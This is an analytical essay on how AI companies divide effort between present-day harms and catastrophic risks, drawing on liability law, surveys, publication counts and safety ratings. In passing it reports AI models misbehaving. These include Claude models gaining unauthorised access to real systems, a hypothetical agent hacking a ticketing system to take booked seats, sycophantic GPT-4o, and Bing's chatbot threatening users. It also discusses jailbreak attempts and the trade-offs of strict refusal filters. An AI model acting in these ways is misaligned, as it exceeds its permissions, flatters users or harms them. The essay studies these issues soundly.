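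These rules conflict less if a company uses them for different decisions. A limit on the worst outcomes suits the decision to release a model, which is mostly a yes-or-no question. A company can divide its budget by how much harm the next dollar would prevent, reserving a modest share for each kind of risk while the estimates remain poor. Checking severity helps with both decisions, mainly by catching grave harms that look small when totaled in money.

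### When a company cannot pay for the worst case

So far the example has counted losses to everyone. A company that looks only at its own losses gets a different answer, because it can't pay out more than it has. Suppose the company could pay at most $20 billion. If B happened, other people would bear the remaining $80 billion. The company's own expected loss from B is therefore:

*$20 billion × 1/10,000 = $2 million a year*

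For society, the expected loss from A is twice that from B. For the company, if it compensates A's victims in full, the expected loss from A is ten times that from B, and B would not overtake A until B's probability exceeded 1 in 1,000. The first $1 million spent on B prevents $5 million of expected loss to society but saves the company only $1 million. Spending it on A would save the company $2 million, so the company would favor A.

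Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) cites the legal scholar Steven Shavell for the point that parties who cannot fully pay for the damage they cause will disregard any liability beyond their assets. The paper is about AI legal services, where a small company with little money can serve thousands of people. A frequent harm can therefore create the same problem as a catastrophe, because A's $20 million would bankrupt many start-ups.

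The direction of the distortion is also uncertain, because people who lose $2,000 often don't sue. If only one in 20 of A's victims recovered the money, A would cost the company $1 million a year, and B would again be the larger private loss. Besides neglecting catastrophes because its assets are limited, a company will neglect small, widespread harms if enforcement is weak.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examined whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt AI developers. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, chose that figure as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and concluded that Google's parent company, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it but many start-ups could not. Some of the financial data is now badly out of date. For example, Trout used a valuation of about $60 billion for Anthropic, and later funding rounds valued it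 several times higher. But a company's market value is not cash, and it could collapse after a disaster, when victims would need compensation.

Trout came to think that limited assets were not the main problem even for the weaker companies, which contradicted Trout's earlier work. Other pressures seemed at least as important, including the race for market share, competitors' ability to use a company's safety research without paying for it, and founders' overconfidence. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents. This is only an intuition, though a plausible one. The Delphi study similarly describes a moral hazard, in which developers face competitive pressure against caution while users and the wider public bear the harm.

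Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposed a remedy modeled on the rules for nuclear power. A developer would be liable for certain catastrophes whether or not it was at fault, up to a cap well above what it could pay itself, and would have to carry insurance. In the example, adding $20 billion of insurance to the company's own $20 billion would raise the covered loss to $40 billion. B would then cost the company and its insurer an expected $4 million a year. This is closer to the expected cost to society of $10 million, but the increase affects the company's choices only if the insurer charges less when the company reduces the risk.

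### How companies set priorities in practice

Interviews with people who work on responsible AI suggest that companies seldom follow any of these rules. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people at 13 companies, in industries including healthcare, finance and entertainment, between July and September 2023. They asked what had persuaded companies to give the work higher priority, and the most common answers were publicity and the law. Ten of the 16 said that responsible AI ultimately came second to a useful product and financial success.

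Every participant mentioned fear of bad press, but good publicity had little effect. Several kept lists of other companies' public failures to show to managers, and one called this the most effective argument. But fear of bad press also led one company to hide its responsible-AI work in case journalists found fault with it.

Nearly all participants mentioned legal compliance, and some companies went beyond current requirements to prepare for stricter ones or to discourage regulators from imposing them. One participant also mentioned lawsuits that might fail in court but still make embarrassing documents public. But rules against collecting data on characteristics such as gender can prevent staff from measuring discrimination, and one participant described using people's pronouns as a substitute.

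Staff made more progress when they could connect their work to sales. When one team wanted more data, a staff member persuaded them that a more transparent product would encourage users to share it. Customers' opinions seemed to matter most in healthcare and finance. Budgets for responsible AI also rose in good economic years and fell during hiring freezes.

The sample is small, and Wang and colleagues recruited it partly through their own contacts and social media. A much larger review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), supports the general picture. Several of its authors work at Microsoft. The review examined 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025, of which 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. More than 120 studies reported that companies often gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other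 AI development. Staff described short deadlines that left time for only superficial tests of bias, and start-ups had even more trouble finding time and money.

Some things have improved. In one study in the review, 26 practitioners interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Recent studies also describe more specialist jobs and more routine fairness testing.

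Practitioners ranked privacy first in all four studies that compared their concerns, while the rank of fairness varied. Deng and colleagues attribute privacy's position largely to privacy law. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which looked at the world's largest companies, partly fits this pattern. It found that 49 per cent of the top 100 were responding to discrimination, a long-standing legal risk, but only 9 per cent were responding to overreliance and unsafe use.

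Law, reputation and revenue are somewhat useful guides because they bring in information from outside the company, and because fines and lost customers give it a financial reason to address harms. But they draw attention mainly to harms that someone has already noticed. In the example, A would get attention once customers complained to a journalist or a regulator. B would have no victims to complain, so before the frontier laws, attention to it would have depended mostly on executives' own concern.

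Deng and colleagues also found several studies warning that using profit to argue for responsible AI can reduce it to a branding exercise. A company might fix the faults that embarrass it but leave a similar harm unaddressed when the victims have less access to the press.

Wang and colleagues used "responsible AI" mainly to mean fairness, ethics and algorithmic bias, and conducted their interviews before most frontier safety frameworks existed. The staff they interviewed competed with product launches for time and money. Their accounts are good evidence that commercial work can push aside work on present-day harms, but they do not show whether work on catastrophic risk does the same.

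## Does work on catastrophic risk take effort away from present-day harms?

Staff who work on bias or privacy often lose out to product launches. Critics of catastrophic-risk work suspect that these staff have a second rival inside the same companies. As a claim about company resources, the crowding-out argument has four premises:

1. A company has limited staff, computing power and management attention.
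2. Work on catastrophic risk draws on the same supply as work on near-term harms.
3. Whatever catastrophic-risk work takes would otherwise have gone to near-term harms.
4. The harm that people suffer as a result outweighs whatever the catastrophic-risk work prevents.

If the first three claims are true, work on catastrophic risk crowds out work on present-day harms. Someone who accepts them could still think the company had chosen well, so the argument also needs the fourth claim.

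### Proponents and critics

Most proponents make a looser claim about public debate. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. It argued that this talk encourages countries to race each other and lets a small group of technology executives dominate discussion of regulation. Timnit Gebru called the talk a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted to concentrate on known problems, such as biased data and the loss of privacy. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also argued for attention to current problems.

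The philosopher David Thorstad argued that companies use existential risk to present themselves as careful, which reduces the pressure on them to fix the harms they cause now. Clegg's position complicates this argument a little, since an executive can also use present-day harms as a reason to delay rules about future ones.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt these statements as a formal argument and found it largely unsupported. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper does not come from a neutral party, but some of its objections are good. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about regulation, usually by playing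 risks down.

Later events have weakened another of the paper's objections to the distraction argument. Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which gave little sign that catastrophic risk was distracting lawmakers from present-day harms. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill on catastrophic risk, and since then Colorado and the European Union have narrowed or postponed rules on AI in everyday decisions. These events fit the distraction argument better, although they have other possible explanations.

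The paper also cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that funding for AI ethics organisations and online searches about the topic had held steady or grown as existential risk became prominent. This is evidence against a general collapse of interest, but it is weak evidence about any one company, which could cut its fairness team while donors elsewhere gave more.

### Do the premises hold?

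Any company has limited resources in a given month, so the first premise is true in the short run, but executives can change the limit over a year or two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey of business leaders, conducted with the consultancy McKinsey. In 2025, 48 per cent of respondents named limited resources or budgets as a main obstacle to responsible AI, and 59 per cent named gaps in knowledge and training. Yet among companies with at least $30 billion in revenue, only 22 per cent expected to spend $50 million or more on responsible AI, which is about a sixth of 1 per cent of revenue for a company with exactly $30 billion. Most of these businesses probably use AI rather than build frontier models, but the figures suggest that executives choose to keep responsible-AI budgets small.

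The second premise is true of some resources and false of others. A chemist who tests a model's knowledge of nerve agents would not otherwise be studying how it handles regional accents. Generalists, such as the engineers who retrain models and the managers who approve releases, are more likely to work on both kinds of harm. Anthropic's Safeguards team, for instance, deals with both fraud and weapons. Executive attention may be the scarcest shared resource, because a company can hire more engineers more easily than it can free up its chief executive's time.

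Swoboda and colleagues mostly reject the argument but concede that some trade-offs are real. In their example, someone worried about current harms might prioritize cleaning bias and toxic language out of training data, while someone worried about existential risk might think it ineffective.

The third premise is the hardest to establish, because it is about what a company would have done otherwise. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 900 build products, 50 work on near-term harms and 50 on catastrophic risk (the numbers are invented). It then moves ten more people to catastrophic risk. If they come from the other two groups in proportion to size, near-term work loses about half a person:

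*10 × 50/950 ≈ 0.5*

But if the company has capped its total safety staff at 100, near-term work loses all ten, or a fifth of its team. The amount of crowding out therefore depends heavily on which kinds of work share a budget. Under a single safety budget, the two kinds compete directly, which may be a hidden drawback of putting them under one office, an arrangement that otherwise has many advantages.

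Team closures offer a little evidence about which of these cases is more realistic. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, it did not promise the team's resources to work on present-day harms. If catastrophic-risk work were the main limit on bias work, we would expect bias teams to grow when catastrophic-risk teams shrank. Nobody has documented such growth at any of the companies that closed catastrophic-risk teams, though few outsiders could see it.

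Whether the fourth premise holds depends partly on the company's rule for weighing harms, but under any rule it also depends on which work is displaced. A fairness team's least useful project might be a test that repeats an earlier one, and dropping it would do little harm. Losing the only person who checks how a chatbot answers suicidal teenagers would do a great deal of harm. A general claim that bias matters more than extinction, or the reverse, doesn't help a company choose between two specific projects.

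### The mirror argument

Some of the same reasoning suggests that immediate demands take effort away from work on long-term risks. A lawsuit has a plaintiff and a court date, and a product has a launch date. Long-term work has no plaintiff or deadline, so a busy company keeps putting it off.

Companies react quickly to harms that embarrass them. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate and biased images, and Google took the feature offline after its chief executive called the results "unacceptable". Swoboda and colleagues cite this as evidence that brand management keeps companies' attention on the present. The wrongful-death lawsuits over chatbots probably have a similar effect, and OpenAI's tests for self-harm and emotional reliance have expanded considerably since the first of them. But the argument that present-day harms take effort away from catastrophic risk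 has the same weakness as the reverse argument. A company that is afraid of losing in court may hire new people instead of moving them from catastrophic risk, and no study seems to have measured which happens.

Unlike lawsuits, product deadlines put pressure on both kinds of work. For example, when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, it had researchers studying emotional reliance, a present-day harm, but had not yet made their work part of the release process. AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) blamed competition for market share for OpenAI's decision to release the update quickly despite conflicting test results. The researcher Nathan Lambert thought the flattery was an honest technical mistake by a company more interested in useful answers than in keeping people hooked. Both could be right, since a company catches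 more honest mistakes when it is in less of a hurry.

Stuart Russell, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, has a similar complaint about severe risks. He says that the race for capabilities has become more extreme and that companies have backed away from promises to match their safety measures to what their models can do. If companies can set aside both a sycophancy test and a promise to pause in order to meet a launch date, staff working on present-day harms and staff working on catastrophic risks have more reason to blame the deadline than each other.

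The opposite argument, that work on present-day harms takes effort away from catastrophic risk, was also stronger before 2026. California and Europe now legally require developers of frontier models to report on catastrophic risk, so work on it now has some deadlines of its own, and more of them than work on discrimination by chatbots.

### What companies publish

Company budgets are mostly secret, so researchers have looked at publications instead. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. The researchers used keywords and a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used a language model to sort those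 into eight categories by title and abstract.

The companies increasingly concentrated their work on alignment and testing, which mostly deal with a model before release. They paid less attention than before to problems that appear in use, including bias. Strauss and colleagues say at one point that only academic researchers now pay attention to ethics and bias, but elsewhere they make the weaker and probably safer claim that such research is far more prominent in academia.

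A search for papers on high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and false statements by models, matched 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities'. Only six of the companies' papers, adjusted for shared authorship, dealt with behavioural problems such as persuasion and sycophancy, and none covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

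The 4 per cent figure is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The AI Disclosures Project, where Strauss and colleagues did the research, nevertheless wrote in its summary that 96 per cent of corporate "safety" outputs stop before release. The paper gives the proportion of papers on each topic that count as safety research, and applying those proportions to the companies' totals gives a figure closer to one in eight, which is still low. The universities' figure is also low, at 6 per cent, even though academics have no products to launch.

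### Why papers are a poor measure of effort

A lot of work on present-day harms never becomes a paper, including Microsoft's thousands of product reviews and most of the filters that stop chatbots from producing abuse. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection, which they treat as a sign of neglect. But the large developers all run such filters, so the low count may instead reflect how little of this work companies choose to write up.

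Companies also have reasons not to publish some results. A paper showing that a model discriminates could help someone sue its developer, whereas a paper on a hypothetical future system carries little legal risk. The number of papers fell at several institutions between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which was reportedly holding back research for competitive reasons. If companies became more secretive about bias than about alignment, they would publish less work on bias even if the teams stayed the same size.

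The categories also do not cleanly separate work on present-day harms from work on catastrophic risk. "Alignment" here includes making a model helpful and harmless to its users, so an increase in alignment papers does not necessarily mean more work on catastrophic risk. Each paper could have only one label, and the model that assigned the labels put several papers on sycophancy under alignment, although sycophancy is a present-day harm. The collection also omits papers that appeared only on Meta's website and the main version of one of OpenAI's best-known alignment papers, which has about 13,000 citations.

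The trend may still be real, but its cause is unclear. The working paper's abstract on its publisher's site says attention to bias waned as "commercial imperatives and existential risk concerns have taken precedence". Another version of the abstract reports the decline without the explanation. The paper's discussion argues for both causes, pointing to the shared origins of alignment research and existential-risk philosophy, but it doesn't test either. Even if both contributed, it matters a great deal which was larger, because a company that neglects bias to sell more subscriptions won't start working on it if its bioweapons team is closed.

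Survey figures from Stanford HAI suggest that work on fairness can decline for reasons other than concern about catastrophic risk. The proportion of businesses working to reduce risks to equity and fairness fell from 29 per cent in 2024 to 22 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, the proportion working on inaccurate outputs rose from 55 to 71 per cent, and on cybersecurity from 53 to 61 per cent. Only 6 per cent were working on risks to national security, so fear of catastrophe is unlikely to have drawn many people away from fairness. These businesses seem to have turned to problems that stop a product from working. The 2025 survey added two risks to its list and left out China, so small changes may mean little, but a fall of seven percentage points is noticeable.

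Evidence of crowding out is weaker at academic conferences. Across six leading AI conferences, papers on fairness and bias rose from 408 in 2024 to 462 in 2025, while papers on security and safety rose from 521 to 641. Fairness papers became a slightly smaller share of the two categories' combined total, but their number did not shrink, as critics usually mean when they say one kind of work is crowding out another. Paper counts cannot show whether fairness research would have grown faster without the competition.

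### Which tests developers report

Developers also reveal some of their priorities through the test results they report when they announce a model. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had reported results on nine public tests of safety and responsible AI. Most of the 63 possible results were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the tests. By contrast, almost every developer reported results on shared tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding.

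The empty entries are spread across both kinds of risk. The nine tests include BBQ, which measures social bias, Cybench, which measures hacking skill, and WMDP, which covers knowledge useful for making weapons of mass destruction. Developers don't generally skip BBQ while reporting Cybench and WMDP, as we would expect if they had replaced work on bias with work on catastrophic risk.

Stanford HAI notes that developers run internal tests on these subjects and hire people to attack their models, but rarely publish results that outsiders can compare. Fairness is also hard to reduce to a standard score, because a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a clinic. Companies that follow a frontier framework often publish their own tests for weapons and hacking when they release a model, so catastrophic risk may get more public reporting than this table suggests. The table does show a fairly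 clear gap between reporting what a model can do and reporting whether it is safe.

### Does talk of extinction make people care less about bias?

The claim that talk of catastrophic risk distracts the public from present-day harms is easier to test, because researchers can show people alarming headlines and ask what they think. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments online in 2024 with 10,800 participants, each of whom took part in only one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

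Participants in each experiment fell into four groups. One read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risk, another read about immediate harms, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would respond to the subject and not to differences in writing. They then asked about three things:

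- *Capability*: how likely AI is to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem.
- *Likelihood*: how likely the problem is to occur within ten years.
- *Impact*: how significant it would be if it did occur.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall. In the first experiment, the same headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this was weaker in the third. In the third experiment, every group rated immediate harms above existential ones, both in AI's capability to cause them and in the likelihood that it would.

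In the second experiment, however, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for testing many hypotheses, the P-value (the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if there were really none) was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third experiment was larger and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within what chance could produce. The earlier result was probably a fluke, but the paper's title still slightly overstates its evidence. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction, and they measured the effect of one short reading session, not of years of news coverage.

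The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

### Public concern is not a company budget

Survey ratings can't show whether work on catastrophic risk takes resources from present-day harms, because a respondent can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, while a manager has to divide a limited number of engineers between them. The ratings could show no distraction even if every AI company were cutting its fairness team to pay for tests for bioweapons risks.

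Another difference is that Hoes and Gilardi surveyed members of the public, who don't decide how to staff a laboratory. Executives know more about AI, have money at stake, and in some cases founded their companies out of concern about catastrophe, so five headlines would be unlikely to change their minds.

The experiments bear on companies indirectly. Interviews with company staff suggest that bad publicity and the law are two of the main reasons companies give work on present-day harms more priority. Both depend partly on what the public cares about, so if alarming headlines had made people stop caring about discrimination, companies would have felt less pressure to prevent it. The results make it less likely that attention to catastrophic risk reduces work on present-day harms in this way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people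 come to see AI as human, accepts that the findings weigh against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible, whatever members of the public think.

### The same companies lead on both

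If work on catastrophic risk took effort away from present-day harms, one might expect the companies that do most about catastrophic risk to handle present-day harms worst. The summer 2026 AI Safety Index allows a rough check. The Future of Life Institute had its seven reviewers grade the nine companies in six areas, with each reviewer covering the areas they knew about, and averaged the grades.

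Two of the six areas correspond roughly to the two kinds of risk. Current Harms covers scores on public safety tests, privacy, watermarks, safety incidents and military use. Existential Safety covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of models used internally, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. The grades were:

| Company | Current Harms | Existential Safety |
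|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Z.ai | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F |
| Meta | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

No company scored higher on Existential Safety than on Current Harms. The three that avoided an F on Existential Safety also had the three best grades on Current Harms, while xAI and Mistral failed both. So there is no sign here that companies do well on catastrophic risk by neglecting present-day harms.

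This pattern could appear even if crowding out were real, for at least three reasons. The most important is wealth. Suppose one company has 100 safety staff and another has ten, and each divides them equally between the two kinds of risk. The larger company will probably do better at both. But within each company, moving a person to catastrophic risk still leaves one fewer person working on present-day harms, and a comparison between companies can't reveal that trade-off.

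Openness could also raise both grades at once. The reviewers relied mainly on public documents, along with a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. A company that publishes a lot gives reviewers more to credit in every area. A secretive company may get a low grade for good work that outsiders can't see. The Existential Safety grade depends partly on published research, so it has some of the same problems as counting papers.

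The third reason is that the same panel graded both areas, though not every reviewer graded every area. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, and a reviewer who thinks well of Anthropic in general may grade it slightly generously throughout, even in good faith. Outsiders can't check for this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

The gap between the two columns also gives only weak support to the mirror argument, even though no company scored worse on present harms than on existential risk. The reviewers graded against absolute standards, and a credible plan for controlling superhuman AI is much harder to produce than a watermark. A company could spend most of its safety budget on existential risk and still deserve a D. Six companies received an F for existential risk, which leaves little variation to compare. The Current Harms grade relies heavily on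 standard tests, and the institute admits that it probably understates harms such as self-harm and AI-related psychosis.

A better test would follow the same companies over time. The Seoul commitments of 2024, for example, gave 16 organisations a new reason, unrelated to the state of their fairness teams, to work on severe risks. Someone with the companies' staffing records, which outsiders do not have, could check whether work on bias shrank at those companies over the next two years, compared with similar companies that had not signed. They could also check whether the people who left that work moved to catastrophic risk or to product development.

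## When the same measure helps with both, and when measures conflict

Competition for staff and money matters less when the same work reduces both kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that such work exists because present-day harms and catastrophic risks share some causes. Both had helped write the 2023 statement on extinction and collect signatures for it, and they were replying to critics who called the statement a distraction.

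One shared cause is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. Brauner and Chan give the example of a system that was meant to allocate health care according to need, but used past spending to estimate need. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the system discriminated against them. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same fault in a more capable system. Asked to book cinema tickets, an AI might hack into the ticketing system and take seats that other people had already booked.

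The other cause is competitive pressure combined with weak accountability. Brauner and Chan say that Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. They also cite the Dutch tax authority, which adopted AI risk profiles to be more efficient and wrongly accused families of fraud, pushing tens of thousands into poverty.

The argument works well for loss of control, which is roughly unreliability in a much more powerful system. It works less well for deliberate misuse. A model that helps a novice make a chemical weapon is doing what its user asked, so making it follow instructions more reliably would not help. Competition and weak accountability still contribute to the risk of misuse.

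### One case of each measure

Testing before release is the most obvious measure that helps with both. Before it launched one of its tools, Anthropic built new ways to detect misuse, an option to disable the tool for suspicious accounts, and protections against prompt injection. Those defences could stop a fraudster as well as someone planning a serious cyberattack. After release, Anthropic runs several classifiers (versions of Claude that watch for breaches of the company's rules) at once. Each classifier looks for a specific type of harm, as does each test. A bias audit and a test of whether a model helps with weapons can share engineers, software and a place in the launch schedule, but a good result on one is no evidence about the other.

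Incident reporting also helps with both present-day harms and catastrophic risks. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), the company was analysing what happened, planned an independent review with METR, and had already changed its alignment and security work. A company could follow the same steps after a chatbot gave a suicidal user bad advice. Bias is harder to detect this way, because a single poor answer to a patient looks like an ordinary mistake unless the reporting system records who was affected and somebody compares the reports.

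Microsoft's arrangements have a related gap. Employees, customers and outsiders can report concerns about how a model performs, which could include bias. But under its frontier framework, Microsoft reserves the full response, with an investigation, reports to regulators and a follow-up review, for serious incidents that may threaten public safety or national security.

Outside audits have their best record on bias. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software for classifying people's gender from their faces was less accurate for some groups than for others. Brauner and Chan think that audits could also catch AI systems that evade human control or copy themselves. That seems plausible, but an auditor looking for loss of control may need access to models that the company hasn't released, whereas someone with a varied set of photographs can test a face-analysis product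 from outside. An audit law would help with both kinds of harm only if it gave auditors access to unreleased models as well as products.

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update after a few days. The harm built up over many conversations, so stopping early prevented most of what might have followed. Withdrawal is much less useful against a single catastrophic attack, which may be over before anyone reacts. It also fails if someone has stolen the model's weights or the developer has published them, since copies will keep running elsewhere. Microsoft encrypts the weights of its high-risk models and limits who can access them. This is a frontier security measure, but it also preserves the company's ability to withdraw a model that turns out to be biased.

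### Monitoring and privacy

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. A user trying to get past a model's refusals may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one works. A company will miss this pattern if it deletes each request as soon as it has answered, but keeping requests also means storing the trade secrets and medical details in them. In its frontier framework, Microsoft promises to keep weighing safety and security goals against legal and privacy considerations. Microsoft treats existing law and its contracts as limits, but says little about how it will balance these goals within them.

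Many of Anthropic's business customers had "zero data retention", under which the company kept none of their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic's first rule, which took effect on 9 June 2026, required customers who wanted its most capable models to accept storage for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could do so in limited circumstances, such as when software flagged possible harm. Every access was recorded in a log that the reviewers could not alter.

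Customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. OpenAI previewed an alternative on 19 August, and Anthropic announced its own on 1 September. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called Anthropic's change a reversal. Under Anthropic's new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can keep the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen passwords. Any warning goes to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversation. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November.

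OpenAI's version, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), differs in that the company learns of suspected misuse. It receives a signal giving the category and severity, but never the conversation. OpenAI can act on that signal, and the customer can choose to share more to appeal.

When news of Anthropic's plan leaked, the newsletter Popular AI (2026) objected in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving a compulsory copy does not abolish it. Thieves can still steal the copy, and a court might order the customer to hand it over. But nobody can spot a pattern across requests without some record of them, and a bank that holds its own records does not have to trust another company with them. This is a good answer for a bank, but a weaker one when the customer is the attacker, because a warning sent to the customer then goes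 to the attacker. OpenAI's signal handles that case better, with slightly less privacy.

The compromise also doesn't help ordinary users. Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans, so the June rule changed nothing for those users, and the September system wasn't built for them. As a result, a bank's spreadsheets may get more privacy protection than a teenager's messages about despair. But monitoring the teenager's conversation may reveal a risk of self-harm, so there are present-day harms on both sides of this conflict. OpenAI makes one such exception even for its business customers, keeping images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for human review because the law requires it to report them.

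### Restricted models

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology, and is generally available. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Mythos as available only to approved partners. Anyone who can pay can therefore use most of the model's abilities, but only approved partners can use the rest.

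The vetted group may not be the one that most needs help. FIS, a company that runs payment systems for banks, already tests Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems. A rural hospital or a small software firm in a poorer country may face the same hackers without access to those models. Independent researchers also can't check a company's claims about a model they can't use. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reviews work by Kapoor and colleagues, who argue that models with public weights protect users against a sudden change in a company's strategy. That protection may appeal to Anthropic's customers, who saw the terms of access change twice in three months.

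But a company can widen access later, while it cannot take back a published model. Limited release also gives defenders a head start, and when a large supplier fixes a flaw, the small firms that use its software benefit too. These arguments are persuasive for a delay of some months, but much less so for a permanent restriction, because the excluded firms would never get access. Anthropic tells customers who want Mythos to contact their account team, and its list of covered models gives neither criteria for approval nor a date for wider release. Publishing both would answer much of the objection to limited release.

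Lower prices help with only part of the problem. Anthropic has offered Claude at no initial cost to 10,000 scientists around the world. A verified principal investigator (the head of a research project) can add team members to standard accounts free for up to a year. This may help a poorly funded laboratory a lot. But scientists still need separate approval for Mythos, and the verification favours people in established positions.

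### Refusals in biology and security

A company can also let everyone use a model and have it refuse dangerous questions. Microsoft's frontier framework limits these refusals, at least on paper, to harmful information related to a tracked capability at the high or critical level, so a student who asks how a virus spreads should get an answer.

Keeping refusals narrow is difficult because attackers disguise their questions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The company was particularly concerned about universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of questions. A filter that catches disguised questions will usually catch more of the innocent ones too.

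Suppose people ask a model a million biology questions a day, and ten come from someone planning an attack (the numbers are invented). A strict filter stops nine of the ten but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others, or about 10,000 questions. A looser filter stops six of the ten and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the others, or about 1,000. The better choice depends on how much damage the attacker could do with answers to the three extra questions the looser filter lets through, and on what other users would have done with answers to the 9,000 extra questions the strict filter blocks.

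The legitimate users most likely to be blocked by mistake are virologists and security testers, because their questions most resemble an attacker's. A tester who can't get help may leave a real flaw open, so blocking these users could increase the risk that the filter was meant to reduce. Mistakes can also fall unevenly in other ways. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a finding by Weidinger and colleagues that methods for reducing toxic speech had biased language models against marginalised groups. A weapons filter could have the same fault.

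Supporters of strict filters can reply that an expert has colleagues, journals and perhaps access to a less restricted model, while a novice attacker may have only the chatbot. This is true of most professional virologists, but less true of a self-taught security tester. OpenAI points out that seeing several related interactions makes it easier to tell legitimate activity from misuse. A company that monitors more closely, or vets its users, could therefore refuse fewer requests. But its users would then lose some privacy or access, so the three conflicts partly overlap. Someone without an institution who wants to keep their work private is likely to do badly under any of these policies.

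### Do ethics and safety researchers already work together?

Checking a weapons filter for bias takes knowledge of both AI safety and AI ethics, two fields that have developed largely separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured this separation by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 11,831 by searching for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

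Roytburg and Miller scored each paper based on the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list. By this measure, 44.6 per cent of the papers were purely about safety, 45.9 per cent purely about ethics, and 9.5 per cent mixed. They scored authors in the same way and linked co-authors, keeping only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

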